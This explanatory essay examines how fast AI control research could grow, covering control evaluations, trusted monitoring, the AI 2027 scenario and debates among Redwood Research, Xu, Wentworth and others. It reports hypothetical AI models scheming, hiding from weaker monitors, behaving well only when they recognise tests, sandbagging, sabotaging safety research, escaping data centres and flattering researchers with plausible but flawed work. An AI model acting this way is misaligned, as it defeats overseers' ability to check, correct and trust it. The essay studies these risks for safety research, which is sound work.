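# How quickly AI control research could grow: staff, computing power and the limits of its tests

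## What AI control research is and why its capacity to grow matters

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that develops and tests safeguards against misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The safeguards are meant to keep a system's work safe even if it is misaligned and tries to cause harm. Most involve monitoring what the system does, limiting what it can access, or having people check its most important actions. A fixed set of these safeguards is called a control protocol. Protocols matter most when a company lets AI systems write code and run experiments inside its own network, where a misaligned system could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

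### Control and alignment

Alignment research, by contrast, tries to make an AI system want, or reliably do, what its developers intend. A bank uses similar methods with its staff. It tries to hire honest people, which corresponds to alignment. It also requires a second signature on large transfers, caps the sum that any one clerk can move, and sends in auditors without notice, which corresponds to control. The bank has no particular reason to suspect any of its clerks, but it cannot know their intentions, and one dishonest clerk could cost it a great deal.

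The comparison holds only up to a point, because a clerk works at human speed and an auditor knows roughly what a clerk can do. An AI system can produce work faster than reviewers can read it, and a sufficiently capable one might understand the checks better than the people who wrote them. Researchers therefore usually treat control as a supplement to alignment. It lets people use a system that nobody has shown to be aligned, including for alignment research.

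### How a control evaluation works

Researchers test a control protocol in a control evaluation. One group, often called the blue team, designs the protocol. Another, the red team, plays the part of an uncooperative AI system and tries to make the protocol fail in a setting where the harm is only simulated. The blue team normally commits to its protocol before the red team studies it, so that a good result does not depend on secrecy.

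The test measures how often the protocol prevents the simulated harm and how much useful work the AI system still completes under it. Either measurement alone would mean little, because a company could prevent all harm by switching the system off, or get all the work with no protection by approving everything.

Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 pieces of code in a day, one of them contains deliberate sabotage, and human reviewers have time to read 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of finding the bad piece. Now suppose a monitor ranks all the pieces by how suspicious they look, and the bad one lands among the top 20 half the time. The reviewers' chance rises to 50% for the same hours of reading. Reading 200 pieces would raise it further, but would take ten times the labour and delay a good deal of harmless code. The 50% figure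 also depends on how hard the red team tried to make its sabotage look ordinary, and would have been higher if the red team had tried less hard.

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reviews the work of a stronger, untrusted model. Researchers judge the trusted model too weak or too well understood to scheme against them, but they can't assume this about the untrusted one. In red-teaming with an untrusted model, the strong model plays the adversary, so the test reflects what such a system could do, not only what human testers think of.

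This research requires people to build the test settings, write the tasks, read the records of what the models did, repair the protocol and run everything again. Each run also uses computing power. With more money and staff, researchers could do more of this work.

### The surge in *AI 2027*

The capacity of control research to grow matters because demand for it may rise suddenly. A company might find evidence that its best model is working against it, or a government might force a pause, and either could then want far more safety research within weeks. A surge is a large increase in staff, money or computing power over weeks or months. Some researchers argue that control research could already use one. In 2026, AI companies moved engineers to safety and security work at short notice.

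The most detailed picture of a safety surge is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month until its most capable model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned. The scenario was read well outside the field, including, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), by Vice President JD Vance. It splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, the company races on and people lose control of AI. In the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, and alignment becomes manageable within months.

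At the time of the vote, about ten researchers in OpenBrain's secure project have at least a year's experience of working on the alignment of superhuman systems. The company vets several dozen leading outsiders and brings them in, which *AI 2027* counts as a fivefold increase in expertise. The newcomers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research, and the answers contradict one another so badly that management shuts the model down. The enlarged team then pursues dozens of research agendas in parallel. By November the best-funded of these has produced a replacement, Safer-1, which the scenario describes as "misaligned but controlled". It is misaligned because it still has the wrong aims, and controlled because it reasons in English that the staff can read, so any substantial plotting would come to light.

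Around the turn of the year, hundreds more researchers join. Using Safer-1 as a testbed, they produce Safer-2 by January 2028, and in the story this model is actually aligned. A superintelligent successor, Safer-4, follows in April. The aligned model arrives about three months after the vote, and superintelligence about six months after it. As the staff grows, the government also folds OpenBrain's American rivals into it, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%.

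In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that AI systems do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding in this story, and that hundreds of top human researchers would need "many years" to do the same alone. The speed comes from AI labour, so the story is not a forecast that a research field could reach a solution in one winter by recruiting several hundred people. The recruits add scrutiny and a wider range of opinion, which are needed because nobody fully trusts the AI systems. They read and argue about experiment reports and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. By April, AI systems do most of the work even on the safety case for Safer-4. The alignment team is divided over whether to believe it, and those who ask for more time do not get it.

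OpenBrain's Chinese competitor, DeepCent, also suspects that its model is misaligned. Hundreds of experts in each country claim to have a strategy that would work quickly and cheaply. According to a footnote in the scenario, alignment is a young field with no established best practices, in which at least one expert will vouch for nearly anything. DeepCent adopts a strategy that convinces everyone present, but its next model is also misaligned.

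*AI 2027* does not present its slowdown ending as a plan. The authors write that the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and that they do not endorse many of the actions in it. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level general AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Max Harms is harsher about the slowdown ending. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay written under his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he finds in it "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He grants that *AI 2027* does not present the ending as realistic, and he does not object to a hopeful scenario that is labelled as one, but he thinks it is even less realistic than *AI 2027* suggests. He argues that Agent-4 would foresee the risk of a shutdown and prepare for it, probably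 by getting out of the company's data centres beforehand. He expects political leaders, who are used to managing people, to ask for better oversight when the situation called for a fundamentally different kind of mind. He also thinks the ending overrates people's ability to coordinate. In his view, if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, developers who wanted to continue would take their models elsewhere. He warns that a company which selects hard for models that seem safe is repeating a known mistake, since it may end up with models that only appear safe.

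Most of this concerns whether a surge would happen and whether a misaligned system would allow it. Harms says little about whether the newcomers could do the work. He comes closest when he predicts a bottleneck that the scenario leaves out. As AI workers multiply, he expects the effort of integrating their output to grow much faster than the output. If he is right, the AI labour that makes three months plausible in the scenario would itself be hard to absorb.

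The LessWrong post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* questions whether an AI system could be both transparent to its overseers and able to do research at a superhuman level, as the slowdown ending requires. It argues that models which reason in readable text are unlikely to reach that level, partly because growth in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, appeared to slow during 2025. Later measurements have weakened that evidence. The post put GPT-5 at a little over two hours, but by May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The slowdown ending also depends on the reasoning of such models staying readable, which these measurements do not settle.

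AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since proposed a much slower path in *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The notes to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe "a cautious decade" for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Over ten years, the field could grow in the ordinary way, by training students and letting them become senior, so the capacity to grow quickly matters most if the delay does not happen.

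### What growth would require

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of extra resources it can take in before the added results become small. It depends largely on how much of the work is parallel and how much is serial. Parallel work consists of tasks that people can do side by side, such as writing test tasks for different kinds of software or reading separate batches of records. Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another. For example, a red team cannot attack a protocol until the blue team has finished it, the blue team cannot repair a weakness until someone has found it, and nobody can test a safeguard on next year's model until that model exists.

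The effect on a schedule is simple to calculate. Let *s* be the months of serial work in a project and *p* the months that its present team needs for the parallel part. A team *n* times as large then needs

T = s + p/n

months. Take a project with four months of serial work and eight of parallel work, which occupies the present team for a year. Twice the staff finish it in eight months, four times the staff in six, and ten times the staff in 4.8. No number of people brings it below four. Even this is generous, because the formula treats every newcomer as equal to an existing researcher and leaves out the time that existing researchers spend on training them.

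The slowdown ending also includes both parallel and serial work. Its dozens of research agendas can be pursued in parallel, and several dozen extra people can plausibly take them up. The models have to be developed in sequence, because the staff need Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, and Safer-2 to make sense of Safer-3, whose workings they can no longer follow themselves. Extra researchers would do little to speed up that sequence. In the scenario, it goes faster because AI systems carry out each step at many times human speed.

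Whether control research could grow quickly is therefore more than a question of hiring, and it helps to take it in three parts.

Whether control research can use these resources depends on how well it can absorb newcomers, who need tasks specified well enough to hand over, experienced people to direct them, and access to models and computing power. In *AI 2027*, a core group of about ten takes in several dozen colleagues and then hundreds in roughly three months, but the story doesn't explain how the ten find the time.

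A field can have many experts, spend a large budget and publish a great deal, yet learn little if its results are unsound. In control research, a safeguard that has survived a weak red team can earn the same score as one that would survive a strong one. More evaluations of that quality would make their readers more confident without making anyone safer.

Researchers test safeguards on the models they have, in settings they have built, but the safeguards must later work in real use, on models that may be much stronger. Transfer means that a result from one model also holds for a later or stronger one. A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Both problems arise in *AI 2027* before its endings diverge. Copies of the older Agent-3 review every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much more capable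 than its monitors. Agent-4 also recognises the tests, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well during them. At this stage, the less worried people at OpenBrain argue that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, "it's probably controlled", because Agent-3 is monitoring it.

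## The case that control research could use many more people now

In a short 2024 forum post, *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu argued that much of the alignment field should move to control. Xu himself did alignment research at the Alignment Research Center. He reasoned that researchers should move between the two areas until one more person would reduce the danger from AI by the same amount in either. He guessed that this balance was near an even split among the post's readers, and that those working on alignment had about a 45% chance of doing more good in control.

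Xu doesn't show how he got from an even split to 45%, but the two figures are consistent if few of his readers already worked on control. In a field with 100 people in alignment and 10 in control, an even split would put 55 in each. That would require 45 of the 100 alignment researchers to move, and control would grow to five and a half times its former size. Xu was writing about how to divide an existing field, but if he was right, control could grow to several times its size and the last person to join would still be as useful there as in alignment. He also suggested that control might be easier than alignment to do "during crunch time", and easier for AI systems to automate.

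Redwood Research, an organisation that develops control methods, did the work that had impressed Xu. It had already argued something similar in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which recommends investing in control "to an extent at least similar to alignment". One of the essay's writers replied to Xu in the thread with lower figures of about 20% of all AI safety work and perhaps 30% of the safety work at AI companies. These figures cover only black-box control, which relies on what a model can and can't do and doesn't use its internal workings, whereas Xu meant all kinds of control.

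Another commenter thought that the even split suited Xu's broad definition, but that his claim about tractability applied mainly to black-box control. Someone else objected to dividing research into control and alignment, because much of it, including the study of models' internal workings, could count as either. That commenter wanted more effort on control but thought Xu's recommendation too strong. All of these percentages are guesses, and they refer to different categories. The people who offered them agree that control should grow, but others in the thread, including Wei Dai, doubted that it deserved priority.

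### What the case rests on

Xu and Redwood Research do not set their case out as a list, and neither was writing about a surge. Applied to rapid growth, their argument needs five things to be true:

1. Control needs no fundamental breakthrough.
2. The work divides into projects that separate groups can do side by side.
3. Researchers can measure whether a project has succeeded.
4. People from security and software engineering can do much of the work.
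5. More computing power produces more evidence.

Control research doesn't need a breakthrough because it asks an easier question than alignment research. An alignment researcher has to find out what a model's goals are, and a deceptive model can behave well for as long as its developers are watching. Redwood Research argued that no technique known at the time could reliably determine a model's goals. A control researcher needs to know only whether the model can get past a given set of safeguards, and people can investigate that by trying to get past them themselves. Xu adds that researchers can assume some level of ability and some degree of misalignment and work out what follows, without first deciding what deception is or how likely it is.

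Redwood Research limits this claim to the first systems that could substantially reduce the risk from their successors, for example by speeding up safety research. It expects control to fail against much more powerful systems. The claim would be false if models became too capable to control before they became useful enough to help, or if developers had no trusted model good enough to check the others. Redwood is confident that GPT-4 was not scheming, or secretly working against its developers to gain power, and its argument depends on this. It writes that it would be "much more pessimistic" if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against it. A company that wants a stronger checker than GPT-4 has to establish the same confidence in the new model.

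Several groups could plausibly work on control at the same time. The main kinds of technique in Redwood Research's essay are better human review, cheap automatic monitoring, limits on what untrusted models can see and do, and ordinary security. Different teams can work on these, each with a different kind of software. Redwood has also published *7+ tractable directions in AI control*, a list of projects for independent researchers with little background in the field and little computing power. Its seven easy projects and three harder ones are a good start for a few dozen people, but several hundred would need a much longer list.

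The projects are less separate than the list suggests, because the parts of a protocol affect one another. Redwood Research found this with the techniques in its first control paper. If one team restricts a model's access while another adjusts the monitor, someone has to test the two changes together. Seven techniques make 21 pairs and 70 make 2,415, so someone would have to decide which pairs mattered enough to test. If combining techniques turned out to be most of the difficulty, extra teams would mainly produce parts that a small group then had to fit together.

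Still, a newcomer to control usually has a recognisable task. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Anthropic researcher Marks (2025) points out that people who design training algorithms agree on which number they are trying to improve, while alignment researchers mostly have no such number. He thinks this makes alignment hard to grow, because outsiders can't see what the work consists of, junior researchers don't know what to do, and nobody can tell which projects deserve more money. The field then relies on the opinions of a few leading people, whose limited time holds everyone else back. In a footnote, he says control is much better placed because its researchers can describe their job as making sure that scheming AI systems fail to cause harm in standard test settings.

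A control researcher who replied to Marks was more cautious. The researcher said that control's advantage over alignment, having a number to improve, is smaller today than it will be when a company has a model that is actually dangerous and can test its real protocol on it. This significantly weakens the case for adding many people now, because they would be improving scores that are only proxies for the ones that will matter.

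The Redwood Research essay suggests that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed an attack or misjudged what the model can do. On those figures, at least four-fifths of the risk comes from faults in the evaluation, which the score does not include. If that part of the risk stayed as large while scores improved, the field could report steady progress without reducing the total risk much.

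Alignment research has also begun to catch up on measurement. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models with hidden behaviours they had implanted, so that others could compare tools for finding them. At least one branch of alignment therefore has a standard test that newcomers can work on, which weakens the contrast Marks drew in 2025.

Richard Ngo, who also replied to Marks, doubts that researchers should try to make their field easy to join. He thinks bad measures are worse than none, and that junior researchers in a confusing field ought to be unsure what to work on. He argues that a field making rapid progress is hard to explain to outsiders, and that the easiest way to make it accessible is to stop making progress. He accepts that some people should do engineering, such as improving cybersecurity, but doubts that they will get far without a firm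 scientific foundation. Control is about as close to this kind of engineering as safety research gets, so his objection is weaker against control than against alignment.

The main reason to think outsiders could contribute is that control resembles cybersecurity. Xu compares the problem to that of a hedge fund, which has to guard against its own staff. Security engineers know how to do that, and governments have long experience of protecting secrets from their own employees. Xu thinks such professionals might also be persuaded by the argument for a good control protocol, whereas alignment has no comparable profession. A Redwood Research employee in the same thread expected that AI companies probably wouldn't write rigorous safety arguments for their systems anyway. If so, outside professionals would have less to judge.

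Redwood Research compares the task to protecting Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose security staff constantly look for weaknesses that thieves could exploit. Controlling AI may be easier in one way, because a model that developers catch in an attack may get no second attempt, whereas a thief whom Coinbase blocks can try again from another address. But the essay judges that controlling AI systems is probably harder overall, and Xu accepts that AI "qualitatively changes the picture". If most of the difficulty comes from new problems, such as predicting what a model might try or training it to attack well, security experience will help less than the comparison suggests. An experienced engineer could restrict a model's network access in the first week, but might need many months to learn to tell whether a model had held back in a test. Redwood Research also says that good control evaluations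 need strong support from the company that owns the model, so outsiders can't do all of this work on their own.

Control evaluations need computing power. In Redwood Research's description, they include attempts to train the untrusted model to carry out the attacks that the red team has found. If a protocol stops an attack in all of 300 independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Both results apply only to that attack in that setting, so the argument for more computing power holds only while people keep supplying new attacks and settings to test. Research without an agreed problem statement has a further difficulty, because researchers can't use more runs to settle what the data would have to show.

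### An invented programme of 50 test settings

Control research can be divided among many people. Suppose a company wants to test its safeguards in 50 kinds of internal work, such as repairing software, preparing training data and managing servers. Each setting needs a working environment, a set of ordinary tasks, a simulated harm for the red team to attempt and a way to score the results.

| Task | When it can start | What a senior researcher must decide |
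|---|---|---|
| Build the environments and write ordinary tasks | First day | Nothing, once there is a template |
| Write the shared software that runs and scores the tests | First day | Which format every setting will use |
| Choose the simulated harms | First day | Which harms are serious enough to test |
| Measure how well the models do the ordinary tasks | When the environments work | Nothing |
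| Design the protocols | When the environments work | How much useful work the company can afford to lose |
| Attack the protocols | When the blue team has committed to them | Whether the red team has tried hard enough |
| Repair the protocols and test them again | When the red team has found a weakness | Whether to continue or drop the setting |

Starting 50 engineers on 50 environments on the first day would be possible but probably a mistake, because without a common format nobody could compare their results. A sensible manager would have two or three environments finished first. Alignment auditing offers some evidence for this. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt described building good test settings in that field as "a huge pain". Marks replied that one test model had taken 8 to 12 person-months, about 30% of which probably went into getting a new training technique to work. He guessed that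 he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of the 50 settings takes two person-months to build and three days of senior time for the decisions in the table. The programme needs 100 person-months of building and 150 senior days. Two senior researchers who can each spare ten days a month need seven and a half months for their part, and they can work alongside the builders. With ten builders, the programme takes ten months, and the senior researchers have time left over. With a hundred builders, the building could be finished in one month, but the decisions would still take seven and a half, so the programme would be only a quarter shorter.

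The company could speed up the programme by writing rules that let engineers make some of these decisions themselves. If the rules saved two of the three days of senior staff time needed for each setting, the decisions would take two and a half months, and the hundred builders would finish the programme four times as fast as the ten. This result depends heavily on the three-day figure, which a real programme would have to measure.

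### Starting now and growing tenfold

The invented programme is short of senior time but still has useful work for newcomers in the first week, which is enough to support the claim that control research could use more people now. The claim that ten times the resources would yield nearly ten times the value is much stronger, and it could be false even if all five premises are true. For it to hold, the number of decisions senior staff can make would also have to grow as fast as the staff, and researchers would have to learn about as much from the 500th test setting as from the 50th.

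Xu's own reasoning gives little support to the stronger claim. If each extra researcher in alignment or control always added as much as the one before, everyone should work in whichever field was better. A near-even split makes sense only if returns fall in at least one field as it grows, and Xu gives no reason to think control is exempt. When a critic in the thread argued that most work is nearly useless unless it addresses a bottleneck, he replied that control had received so little effort that more of it would help show where the bottlenecks are. This is a good reason to add the first few dozen people, but a weaker reason to add the next few hundred, because many of the bottlenecks would be known by the time they arrived.

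Serial work also limits how much very fast AI labour can speed up a project. Redwood Research supposes that a company needs three months to set up its control scheme and other safety measures, and that 30 years of research at the ordinary human pace remain before AI systems can replace all earlier human work. AI systems that sped up research 30 times would finish it in a year, or 15 months with the set-up. At 3,000 times, the research would take a few days but the set-up would still take three months, so the whole project would go less than five times as fast as with the 30-fold speed-up.

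Xu's figures imply that the field of 110 people would grow by a factor of five and a half, but that growth also assumes recruits with relevant knowledge. He was writing for alignment researchers, many of whom would already know the models, the experimental methods and the arguments about scheming. Several hundred engineers from other parts of the industry would need more training, and the people best able to train them would also be the ones making the senior decisions.

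## The case for spending a surge of resources differently

Even if control research could train and use several hundred extra engineers, they might do more good elsewhere. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that control deals with only a small part of the risk from AI. Other critics think control deserves more people, but that alignment deserves far more. People who run training programmes for AI safety think the field already has more good ideas than it is putting into practice. Most of these critics accept that control research could grow, but question how much that growth would be worth. One commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that he had called control unhelpful without arguing that it was intractable.

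### Whether scheming is the main danger

Wentworth starts from a deliberately simple model with two stages. In the early stage, companies have AI systems of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence comes later, and he expects it to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has first solved some hard technical problems. Control research, as he describes it, deals only with deliberate deception by the early systems. Its supporters hope a company can keep those systems in check and use them to solve the problems of the later stage. Wentworth doubts the early systems would kill many people anyway. He worries that they will give the company a wrong answer and that the company will believe it.

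He calls such answers "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. In the scenario he thinks most typical, a company asks its early system how to align a superintelligence, and the system returns slop. Nobody can test the answer safely, because a real test would mean building the superintelligence. The company's alignment team, which has only worked with weaker models, approves the plan, and the company goes ahead. The early system never schemed, so a control protocol would have had no scheming to stop.

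Wentworth gives several variations. Managers might never consult the safety team, or might want the team only for appearances. A large organisation might carry out a good plan in a simplified form that no longer works. The system might flatter researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas, or write a critique of its own proposal that sounds thorough but misses the fatal flaw. Someone might even correctly establish that the system isn't scheming, but that would not make its proposal any better.

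He accepts that early systems might scheme successfully, and finds the estimates of 2% to 20% that he hears from other researchers "pretty sensible", but he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. If he is right, the newcomers in a surge could do everything their managers asked and still leave most of the risk in place. The company would be safer from its own model for some months, but the research it got from that model would be no more reliable.

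One commenter put invented numbers on this model. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe in the early stage and *b* the chance of catastrophe in the later stage for a world that reaches it. The chance of getting through both is

S = (1 − a)(1 − b).

The commenter set *a* at 10% and *b* at 99%, so S is 0.9%. The commenter supposed that spending a billion dollars on control would cut *a* to 5% and raise S to 0.95%, while spending it on alignment would cut *b* to 98% and raise S to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were excellent value and that the model was therefore not an argument against control.

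These numbers still support Wentworth's view of how to divide a surge, because money spent on alignment raises S by 18 times as much as money spent on control. Even perfect control, with *a* at zero, would raise S only to 1%. But the result depends heavily on the risk at the later stage. With *b* at 50%, perfect control would raise the chance of survival from 45% to 50%, a gain few people would call small.

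The formula also treats the two stages as independent, an assumption Wentworth's critics mostly reject. If the early systems do much of the alignment research, a scheming system could sabotage it, and the company would enter the later stage worse prepared. Suppose spending the billion dollars on control cut *a* to 5% and also prevented enough sabotage to cut *b* to 98%. S would then be 1.9%, slightly better than the result of spending the money on alignment. The value of extra control staff therefore depends on how likely early systems are to scheme and how much their scheming would damage research.

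In his reply, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations but a poor argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research. He thought preventing an early system from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a large scale, was so clearly useful that sceptics should have to explain why it wasn't. He conceded that he had never published a detailed estimate of its importance. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control. He said control researchers hoped to do more work on this, but had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem was technically simpler.

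Wentworth replied about eight months later that Shlegeris had not really argued against the core of the critique, and that he himself had not argued against Shlegeris's main assumption. Shlegeris expects scheming by early systems to be likely and hard to fix, while Wentworth expects it to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems. Elsewhere in the comments, Wentworth suggested that simply reading a model's written reasoning might still work at that stage, or that the systems might fail to cooperate with one another. He added that if models kept producing slop and scheming at about the rates seen then, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle. Neither side offered a measurement to settle the matter, so a funder would have to choose between two forecasts.

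Another commenter disputed the goal that Wentworth attributes to control, arguing that early systems only have to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, rather than solve the alignment of superintelligence. Those successors could then take over the safety work. In the commenter's view, this is an easier task, and scheming might be the main obstacle to it. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that people are bad at judging research and that much of the risk comes from flattering, low-quality answers.

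In response to the essay, Alex Mallen pointed out another way to survive. Systems short of superintelligence might produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous, which might lead companies and governments to slow down. Control would help a little by letting researchers do more of this work at the right time, though Mallen thought his argument favoured other kinds of research more. Someone else feared that control would prevent small disasters that might have alarmed people into acting. Someone replied that the same complaint applies to alignment research, and that control might also catch a model misbehaving.

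The longest objection in the comments was that several of the failures Wentworth lists, such as managers never consulting their safety team, are leadership failures that no technical research would cure, and that the rest, such as researchers fooling themselves, would ruin any kind of safety research. Wentworth replied that good technical understanding helps with bad organisations. He argued that in a mature field such as electrical engineering, regulators can write rules from established models, and average practitioners can work without deceiving themselves. He conceded that other areas of AI safety have some of the same problems as control.

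Wentworth's argument doesn't identify a better job for the several hundred engineers in a surge. He wants researchers to gain a deep understanding of how to align systems that don't exist yet, and that work is much harder to divide into tasks for newcomers than building test settings. If he is right about the risk, extra control staff would achieve little, but they might not achieve much more in the research he prefers.

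### How many people alignment should have for each one in control

One LessWrong writer takes a more moderate position, accepting that control is useful but proposing about eight people in alignment for every one in control. The proposal depends on the idea of a "control window", the range of ability in which an AI system could take over were it not for control research.

The author illustrates this with an invented scale of intelligence. Suppose a system needs 200 points to take over a world with only default safeguards, and a reasonable set of control measures raises that to 225. The window is 25 points wide, and further work on control has to restrain even smarter systems, so each new recruit faces a harder problem than the last. The difficulties in alignment research come from training methods and data, which don't look for ways to defeat the researchers, so the author expects alignment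 to get harder more slowly as models improve. The author guesses that control will run out of good ideas about twice as fast as alignment. This is the closest the author comes to denying that control can absorb a large surge.

The author estimates that about 40 of the 750 full-time technical safety staff at established organisations work on control and about 180 on alignment. In a wider count of 1,500 people, which includes independent researchers, fellows and student groups, about 100 work on control and 300 on alignment. The author adapted these figures by judgement from an earlier survey of the field. Because control has fewer people, the author doubles its estimated value per additional person, but still judges it to be about a quarter as useful as alignment. The author doesn't derive the ratio of eight to one from these figures, and writes that being wrong by a factor of two would not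 be a terrible mistake.

A commenter agreed that alignment should have more people than control but preferred a ratio of three or four to one. AI companies already want to improve the alignment of their current and next models, partly for safety and partly because well-behaved models sell better. They will therefore pay for much of that work themselves, and an outsider who joins it adds less. The commenter also thought the post underestimated control, because a company can deny a model the chance to plan in secret and can block or examine its suspicious actions. Preventing a model from running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company seemed achievable to the commenter, and it would leave a misaligned model with fewer ways to sabotage its successors.

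The author replied that the ratio was meant for the whole field, including the companies. If the companies spent 16 times as much on alignment as on control, and outsiders produced about as much work as the companies, the outsiders should aim for a ratio of only about five to one. The best use of a surge therefore depends on who pays for it. A government or charity funding safety has more reason to choose control than the overall ratio implies, because the companies already have commercial reasons to fund alignment.

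Another commenter preferred a ratio of two or three to one. They argued that monitoring is useful well before a model could take over, because it also catches an imperfectly aligned model that cheats on tasks people find hard to check. Someone else thought the window opens earlier than the author assumes, because a model too weak to take over could still hold back on safety research or sabotage it, and so make the next model more dangerous.

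These disagreements affect control's growth less than they seem to. Suppose a surge added 1,000 people to the two fields, which have 40 and 180 people by the narrower count.

| Alignment staff for each person in control | Alignment staff after the surge | Control staff after the surge | Growth in control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 1,084 | 136 | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 976 | 244 | 6.1 times |
| 3 | 915 | 305 | 7.6 times |
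| 2 | 813 | 407 | 10.2 times |

Even the ratio least favourable to control would more than triple its staff. The eight-to-one proposal would take the extra people for alignment from other areas, such as interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), and doesn't require anyone to leave control. People who favour very different ratios could therefore agree on the first hundred recruits.

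A stronger case for alignment is that hardly anyone works on its hardest part. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody in AI safety was working directly on how to align superintelligence. They counted control as indirect work, along with policy and tests of what models can do. They later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they were neutral on whether the situation was good or bad. One researcher replied in the comments that a few hundred people probably did direct alignment work, including research on supervising stronger systems and on how models generalise from their training.

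The two sides mean different things by alignment. Most of those few hundred people study current models and hope their methods will work on stronger ones. Wentworth distrusts that kind of hope. A company that followed the eight-to-one ratio could hire 900 people to make its next model better behaved without addressing the problem that worries him most.

Progress in alignment is hard to measure, as Marks described, which is another reason not to send most newcomers there. In an AXRP interview, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), two of control's main advocates said it was unclear whether training a model on better feedback would make it more or less likely to act against its developers. The eight-to-one proposal's author grants that control has the advantage in measuring progress, but replied to a commenter that control's tests can mislead too.

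The author also raises the possibility that control makes models worse, because models that learn from their training data that developers treat them as enemies might come to behave like enemies. The author gives this only a little weight, and notes that it is an argument against using control at all, whatever the size of the field. One commenter doubted that a model so easily influenced would be much use to anyone, and thought developers could reduce the risk with little effort by being honest with their models.

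All these ratios assume that people can sort research into alignment and control, which one commenter on Xu's proposal disputed. Some theoretical work on having AI systems debate each other clearly belongs to alignment, and cutting a model off from the internet clearly belongs to control. But the commenter put a long list of topics in both categories, including interpretability, models that criticise other models' work, detecting unusual behaviour, and searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. On that view, the people whom one author wants to move from interpretability to alignment are already working partly on alignment.

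One of Redwood Research's writers agreed that sorting projects this way was not very productive. The writer said the distinction concerns why a company thinks it is safe. A company relying on control believes its model couldn't do serious harm without being caught, while a company relying on alignment believes the model wouldn't try. A company needs to know which it is relying on when it decides how to use a model. Redwood had suggested that a company with a strong team and a weaker one should put the stronger team in charge of control, at least for the risks of the following eight years. The objector accepted using the distinction to choose this kind of plan, but not to divide research.

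The overlap would help in a surge because newcomers could begin with work that both fields can use: building test settings, measuring what models can do and searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Managers would not have to settle the ratio between the fields until they assigned people to more specialised work.

### Whether anyone would use the results

Research improves safety only when a company or government acts on it. Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) argue in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that companies and governments lack the coordination or political will to use all the good technical and policy ideas that are ready. They think that each additional researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the most talented 10%, and that the field lacks people who can run programmes, manage staff, found organisations and explain research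 to others.

They support this with figures on training and hiring. About 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would train about 300. Organisations that advertise a research job often get dozens of qualified applicants. For other jobs, they may get hundreds of applications but find at most five people who meet the basic requirements.

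Topaz and the other two writers drew on two years of running training programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior people in the field. They also used the post to announce and promote a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists, organised by Kairos, which Topaz co-directs, and Constellation. They don't name the organisations behind the hiring figures, and they estimated the number of research fellows partly by extrapolating from data that ended in late 2024. Kairos repeated the claim about generalists when announcing that it had raised $50 million, but this isn't independent evidence.

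Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reached a similar conclusion about policy. The summary of his report gives a quick estimate that spending on getting safety ideas adopted is less than 10% of spending on research, though Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to compare the two. He cites another estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates for it. He also argues that research makes more sense when there is plenty of time, because a field needs years to reach agreement and companies may build transformative AI before then.

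This objection comes closer than Wentworth's to denying that control research can grow. If each new researcher already adds less than earlier ones did, those hired in a surge that brings only researchers will add even less. But the figures don't show that this is true of control. The number of qualified applicants is a measure of how easily an organisation can fill a job, and is weak evidence of how much good the new employee would do. The claim about falling returns covers all AI safety research, where perhaps one person in twenty works on control. Topaz and colleagues also say only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and decline to say that they matter more.

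Supporters of control also have a good answer, which is that much of the work consists of putting safeguards into use. Before a company can use a protocol from a published paper, its engineers have to connect the monitor to the company's own software, decide who reviews the alarms, and test the whole arrangement on the models the company runs. One supporter of control, replying to the eight-to-one proposal, said that researchers should now spend much of their time preparing to run such tests when the danger is close. People hired to do this would help with adoption as well as research.

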